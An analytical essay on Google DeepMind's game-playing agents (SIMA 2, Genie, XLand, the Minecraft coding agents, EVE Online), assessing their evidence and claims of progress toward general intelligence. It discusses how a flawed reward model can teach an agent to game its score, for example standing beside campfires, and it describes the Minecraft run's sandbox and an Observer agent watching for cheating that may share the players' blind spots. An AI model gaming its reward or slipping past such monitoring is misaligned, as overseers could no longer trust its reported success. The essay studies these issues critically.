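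The team also tried SIMA 2 in *The Gunk*, a story-driven game in which the player cleans up a planet with a suction device. The agent got through the first 15 to 20 minutes with a person supplying the overall plan and giving it instructions. It had no training with the device, but it read the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen and worked out that it should hold down the left mouse button, which shows how Gemini's abilities can help in an unfamiliar game. SIMA 2 also found its way around photorealistic scenes from Genie 3, a world model that generates environments and predicts how they respond to actions.

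### What Gemini could do without the training

The team tested whether Gemini could play the games without special training by prompting unmodified models on the automatically checked tasks from the ten training environments. Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% and Gemini Pro on 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. These models clearly needed training on gameplay. But the comparison covers only environments in which SIMA 2 had practised, so it doesn't measure how much of SIMA 2's advantage over Gemini would remain in a game new to both.

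The baselines are also from 2025. *GTAGym* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose models on 150 tasks based on missions in *Grand Theft Auto V*. The models received screenshots and issued keyboard and mouse actions. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra did best, completing 70.9% of the tasks, compared with 89.8% for people. The model completed every task that involved reaching a destination on foot, but only 8% of the flying tasks and 25% of those that required evading pursuers.

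Those results are strong evidence that general models can act competently on a screen without game-specific training. They are weaker evidence about real-time play, because the 3D world normally pauses while the model computes its next action. The pause removes much of the difficulty of SIMA 2's setting, in which the agent plays in real time from visual input alone. Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, called this "hard mode" in *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. Newer agents can also rely on code. The four agents in Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* wrote their own programs.

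### What the training cost

Learning to play weakened some of Gemini's other abilities. Google DeepMind measured this on benchmarks for writing code (LiveCodeBench), competition mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). The changes are relative to the score of the same model without SIMA training:

| Ability | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
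| Code | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The technical report describes these losses as "only a minor regression". That is reasonable for code, and perhaps by comparison with other projects in which training on actions destroyed a model's ability to hold a conversation, but it is too generous for mathematics and science. The report omits the absolute scores, but if the original model had answered 60% of the GPQA science questions correctly, a relative loss of 19.5% would leave it at about 48%. Guessing would score 25%, because each question has four possible answers, so the model would have lost a third of its advantage over guessing.

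After reinforcement learning, the loss in code more than doubled and the loss in science grew, while mathematics recovered part of its earlier loss. Google DeepMind also writes that this training caused no significant further regression, but without margins of error, it is unclear how many of these shifts are noise. The figures support the claim that SIMA 2 kept most of Gemini's measured ability in these subjects, but not the stronger claim that it became a fluent player "without sacrificing" its reasoning.

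### Memory, long tasks and control

Several of the main limits that Google DeepMind reports for SIMA 2 follow from the need to act quickly. The team chose Flash-Lite over the more capable Gemini Pro because a slower model would respond too late. For the same reason, SIMA 2 can take only a limited amount of recent history into account. It also struggles with long tasks that require many steps of reasoning and checks on whether each goal has been met.

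One partial remedy is to have Gemini Pro direct SIMA 2. The larger model periodically processes recent video, issues the next instruction and writes a summary to use later, while SIMA 2 handles the controls. In one demonstration, a user told the combined system to do the opposite of every later request, and it did so through a series of commands. In another, it followed a diagram to build a campfire. The team reports no success rates for these examples.

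SIMA 2 still has difficulty with precise control, which a better planner would not solve. To hunt a deer in *Valheim*, for example, a player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind and strike quickly. If the deer escapes, the chase requires split-second decisions and some luck. SIMA 2 also has difficulty interpreting complex 3D scenes accurately enough to carry out such tasks.

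## Open-endedness and the claim of progress toward AGI

In the SIMA 2 post, Google DeepMind called the agent "a significant step in the direction of Artificial General Intelligence" (AGI). AGI usually means a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, but definitions vary and the post doesn't give one.

In the 2021 XLand post, DeepMind wrote of "more general agents" but not of AGI, and in the 2024 SIMA post Google DeepMind looked ahead to "more general AI systems and agents". The term AGI appeared with the Genie models, which generate worlds for agents to act in. *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) argued that such worlds would give agents the breadth "required to progress towards AGI". Eight months later, *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) called world models "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI". *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026)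 announced a successor with sound and more advanced physics in October 2026, and Google DeepMind's page for the model, also titled *Genie 4*, repeats the stepping-stone phrase.

The SIMA 2 technical report is more restrained than the post. In its abstract, Google DeepMind calls the agent a step toward "active, goal-directed interaction within an embodied environment". Moufarek and Bolton do not mention AGI in their August 2026 retrospective. They also leave out XLand and AdA, the lab's main attempt to produce general agents in 3D worlds without human demonstrations. Their history goes straight from AlphaStar, the lab's 2019 StarCraft II program, to SIMA.

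It is hard to test whether something is a step toward AGI when nobody has said what would count as AGI. But the posts contain an argument for the claim of progress, and its parts are easier to check. Much of the argument depends on the idea of open-endedness.

### What counts as open-ended

An open-ended process keeps producing new things to learn, with no fixed end point. In the SIMA 2 report, Google DeepMind takes this idea from researchers Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune. Clune, who worked on both SIMA agents, suggested in 2019 that an agent could keep learning if it had access to every type of environment. A neural network could supply these environments by predicting what happens after each action.

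No finite experiment can show that learning never ends. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind offered a more usable definition in a 2024 position paper, *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They call a system open-ended to a particular observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable. Its products are novel if later ones keep getting harder to predict from what the observer knew at any earlier time, and learnable if seeing more of the history makes them easier to predict. Random static on a screen isn't learnable, because watching it for longer doesn't help anyone predict the next frame. A program that prints the counting numbers is learnable but soon stops being novel, because an observer who has spotted the pattern can predict every later number.

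In the XLand post, DeepMind wrote that the training process keeps adjusting the tasks "so the agent never stops learning". It later made a large concession by calling the process only "potentially" open-ended, "limited only by the expressivity of the environment space and agent neural network". Over five generations, XLand's agents did produce new behaviour, and the curriculum kept the tasks learnable. But the games were built from so few parts that someone who had watched a few thousand of them would rarely be surprised by the next. By the 2024 definition, XLand was probably open-ended for a while and would have stopped being so if training had continued. AdA's hidden rules would have delayed that point but not prevented it.

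### The argument, and its premise about breadth

None of the posts sets out the whole argument that this work leads toward AGI. Put together, their claims amount to four premises:

1. Agents that train on a broad enough range of tasks become general.
2. Agents can set and grade their own tasks, so people don't have to.
3. Generated worlds remove the limit on the range of tasks.
4. The skills carry over to the physical world.

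Comparisons between agents of the same design give the clearest support for the premise about breadth. AdA did better when it trained on a larger pool of tasks, and a SIMA agent trained on many games outscored agents that each trained on one. Both results come from tests in environments that the better agent had trained in.

The results in new games are harder to interpret. SIMA 2 did far better than SIMA in *Minecraft* and *ASKA*, but the two agents trained on much the same games, and *Space Engineers* is the only new training environment that Google DeepMind names. The big change was Gemini, so a broader range of games is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. Gemini's training on text and images also seems to be a form of breadth, and a much larger one, and Gemini's poor scores without gameplay training suggest that SIMA 2 needed both. But this means much of the agent's generality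 came from a language model, which is not the route DeepMind proposed in 2021. SIMA had already dropped XLand's generated tasks and its learning from reward.

### Agents that set and grade their own tasks

SIMA 2's self-improvement experiments again used generated tasks. The agent practised in *ASKA*, one of its two held-out games, without human demonstrations from that game.

A Gemini model, the "task setter", receives the current state of the game and gives SIMA 2 an instruction that the agent can probably carry out from there. SIMA 2 makes an attempt. A separate Gemini model, the "reward model", scores the video of the attempt from 0 to 100, using a rubric that covers whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The team then trains SIMA 2 on the scored attempts and uses the improved agent to collect more.

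The researchers first ran the process on a fixed list of tasks, such as "gather the berries" and "extinguish the campfire", to see whether SIMA 2 could improve at them. It initially succeeded on less than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score passed that of people who had played *ASKA* for at least several hours.

The same reward model graded both the training data and the final performance, which weakens this result. Training pushes the agent toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake. The comparison with people may also partly reflect the rubric, which penalises players who wander before getting to the task. The team had adjusted the rubric to agree with human preferences, but only on a small set of recordings. Before this practice, the team had also tested SIMA 2 with programs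 that detect success in *ASKA* from the screen, but it reports no such results for the improved agent.

Even a fairly accurate reward model can mislead an agent that usually fails. Suppose SIMA 2 completes 10 out of 100 attempts, and the reward model passes 9 of those 10 but also 9 of the 90 failures. Half of the attempts it labels as successes are failures. More data may dilute these errors if they are random, but the agent will learn to stand beside campfires if the reward model regularly counts that as putting them out.

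The next experiment included a check that did not depend on the reward model. This time the task setter chose the tasks, prompted to concentrate on gathering, crafting, menus and building. SIMA 2 struggled with *ASKA*'s crafting menu at first, but learned to use it after the task setter focused on that skill. A person then gave the trained agent instructions for working through the game's technology tree, the order in which a player has to obtain tools and buildings. Within an hour it had built a shelter, getting much further than SIMA or the original SIMA 2. Because a person can see directly whether the shelter was built, this is good evidence that the practice taught the agent real skills, although it comes from one game and Google DeepMind does not give the number of runs.

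In the post, Google DeepMind described this kind of improvement as happening "entirely independently of human-generated demonstrations and intervention". This is fair about demonstrations for the practice itself, but more doubtful about intervention, because people wrote the task setter's prompt, calibrated the rubric and supplied the fixed list of tasks.

### Generated worlds as a training ground

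*ASKA* has a limited number of things to build and menus to learn, so an agent that practised there long enough would run out of new tasks. In the Genie 2 post, Parker-Holder and colleagues described the supply of rich and varied environments as a general bottleneck for training embodied agents, which perceive and act from a position inside a world. Genie 3 can generate a new environment from a text prompt, frame by frame, as the agent moves through it. Google DeepMind presents it as the universal world model that Clune proposed.

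To test it as a training ground, the SIMA 2 team had the agent practise in generated city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, then tested the agent in natural scenes, on tasks such as reaching a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most test tasks. The gains in natural scenes suggest the agent had learned more than the layout of particular streets. But most tasks were about navigation, which SIMA 2 could already do in such scenes, and the scores again came from the reward model.

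Genie 3's limitations affect many of the other skills SIMA 2 needs. Parker-Holder and Fruchter explain that agents can perform only a limited range of actions in Genie 3's worlds, and that interactions between several independent agents are hard to simulate. Text is often legible only if the user included it in the prompt, so the generated worlds are poorly suited to practising with menus. A session lasts a few minutes, whereas SIMA 2's attempt at the technology tree in *ASKA* ran for up to an hour.

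These models are early and have improved, but not steadily on every measure. Most examples in the Genie 2 post lasted 10 to 20 seconds, and that model could run in real time only at reduced quality. Google DeepMind says Genie 4 is limited to around a minute of continuous interaction, which is shorter than Genie 3's limit, and warns that objects can shift or change as a simulation goes on.

XLand's software applies its rules exactly, but a world model generates what is likely to happen next and can be wrong, however realistic its images are. According to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025), Parker-Holder told journalists that the aim was a "Move 37 moment" for embodied agents, referring to the move with which the lab's AlphaGo program surprised Go experts in 2016. Go has exact rules, so a strange move that wins is a good move. But when an agent succeeds in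 a strange way in a generated world, it may have discovered something useful or exploited a fault in the simulation, and someone has to try the same thing elsewhere to find out which. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* makes a similar objection in its headline, that creating convincing fake worlds doesn't mean AI understands the real one.

### From games to robots

The premise about the physical world has the least support. Google DeepMind suggests that an agent like SIMA 2 might eventually control a robot through a keyboard and mouse, because SIMA 2 can navigate Genie 3's photorealistic scenes. In a demonstration on the Genie 4 page, a Gemini model writes a plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it renders the simulation. Neither example tests an agent on a physical robot.

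Frederic Besse, a research engineer at DeepMind, told reporters that a robot needs two components, the first being a high-level understanding of the real world and of what needs to be done, along with some reasoning (*SIMA 2 playing different games*). SIMA 2 could plausibly help with that component. It offers much less help with moving joints or gripping objects, because in a game the player presses a key and the software moves the character's arm.

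Togelius, the games researcher, was open to the idea that SIMA 2 could lead to better robots. He thought the real world was harder than video games because a robot can't open a door by pressing a button, but easier because a robot can know exactly what its body can do, while the rules for a player's body differ from game to game. If Togelius is right, practice in many games may teach an agent to cope with more variation than a robot faces, without teaching it the physical skill a robot needs most.

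### Four agents finish Minecraft

In October 2026, agents from another group at the lab got much further in *Minecraft* than SIMA 2 had. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, put four copies of a general-purpose coding agent into a newly generated world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. They gave the agents no strategy or roles. The agents succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes, during which they wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

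The agents controlled their *Minecraft* characters by writing short JavaScript programs for Mineflayer, an open-source library, and received text in return, never the game's images. A program might send the character to certain coordinates and have it mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks, while a plugin worked out the route. Mineflayer also gave the agents information that human players cannot see, such as the blocks behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state.

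This interface let agents solve some perception problems by calculation. The portal to the dragon is in an underground stronghold, and a player can look for it by throwing an item that flies toward the nearest stronghold. One agent threw two of these items from different places, recorded their positions every 50 milliseconds and calculated that their paths crossed 43 metres from the portal room.

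The run therefore bypassed the problem SIMA 2 was built to solve, playing from pixels with a keyboard and mouse, which Faldor and colleagues acknowledge "remains much harder". It is better evidence about long tasks, where SIMA 2 is weak. The agents pursued one goal for more than a day, through 13 steps that depended on one another, and kept shared notes on what they had learned. About 21 hours in, one agent worked out that ten crystals were restoring the dragon's health and that the team could reach them by stacking dirt. The team destroyed all ten and killed the dragon 39 minutes later.

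The model started with extensive knowledge of *Minecraft* and Mineflayer, the game was on Easy difficulty, and the result comes from a single run, so it does not show how reliable the method is. Two community projects had already reported dragon kills by AI, one with 37 ready-made *Minecraft* tools and the other in a fixed world on Peaceful difficulty. This run was new in that the agents had only the standard library and its pathfinding plugin, and wrote everything else themselves.

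The *Minecraft* run weakens the case that an agent has to practise in 3D worlds before it can plan and persist in one, because a coding agent not built for *Minecraft* did both. The run does not weaken the case for SIMA's interface in games that offer no such library, or in the physical world, where no software reports what the agent cannot see. A planner like Gemini 4 Argon might direct a controller like SIMA 2, as Gemini Pro did in DeepMind's earlier demonstrations, but the run did not test that combination.

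### EVE Online

The lab's 2026 partnership with the game studio Fenris Creations is aimed at several of the same weaknesses. *EVE Online* is a space game in which thousands of players have shared one universe since 2003, with an economy, alliances and wars of their own making. Moufarek and Bolton list four research aims:

- **Continual learning:** acquiring new skills without losing old ones.
- **Memory:** keeping and retrieving knowledge for much longer than current models can.
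- **Long-horizon planning:** reasoning over weeks, months or even years.
- **Multi-agent dynamics:** handling cooperation, competition, negotiation and trade on a large scale.

Much of the novelty in *EVE Online* comes from its players, who respond to one another and have kept changing the game for more than 20 years, whereas XLand's novelty came from a program and Genie's comes from a model. That makes *EVE Online* a promising setting for open-ended learning. But the research will begin with an offline copy without live players, so the first experiments will lack the main source of that novelty. The research will then move to *EVE Frontier*, a related game in which the rules of the world can change. The retrospective reports no results from agents in either game. The only finished product it describes is a Gemini-based system that answers new players' questions.

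### What the posts say about safety

The 2021 XLand post does not mention safety. The 2024 SIMA post mentions it only once, in a sentence expressing the hope that future agents will "safely carry out a wide range of tasks". Parker-Holder and colleagues repeated that sentence in the Genie 2 post under a heading about responsible development, and added that generated worlds could let researchers train embodied agents safely.

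In 2025, the Genie 3 and SIMA 2 posts each had a section on responsibility, in very similar language. Google DeepMind had consulted an internal responsibility team on both systems and was limiting access to a small group of academics and creators for Genie 3, and of academics and game developers for SIMA 2. In the SIMA 2 post, it singled out the agent's ability to improve itself as a reason for care. It did not describe any particular way this could go wrong, such as scoring errors that could teach the agent the wrong behaviour, and it reported no safety tests.

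The measures in the 2026 publications are more concrete, but they address different risks. The offline copy of *EVE Online* keeps experimental agents away from live players, and Moufarek and Bolton write that the lab would consider bringing agents into the live game only once their capabilities are mature. Genie 4 was tested for harmful content before its release to paying subscribers and developers, and its video and audio carry a watermark. The Genie 4 precautions cover what people might generate with the model but not what an agent might learn inside it.

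The *Minecraft* paper gives the fullest account of controls on agents. The programs the agents ran in the game could not start other processes or write files, and researchers could pause or stop the run at any time. A fifth agent, the "Observer", checked the players' claims against the record and looked for cheating. Faldor and colleagues call it an independent witness, but it ran on the same Gemini model as the players and might have shared their blind spots. The researchers reviewed a sample of the logs themselves and found no cheating either.
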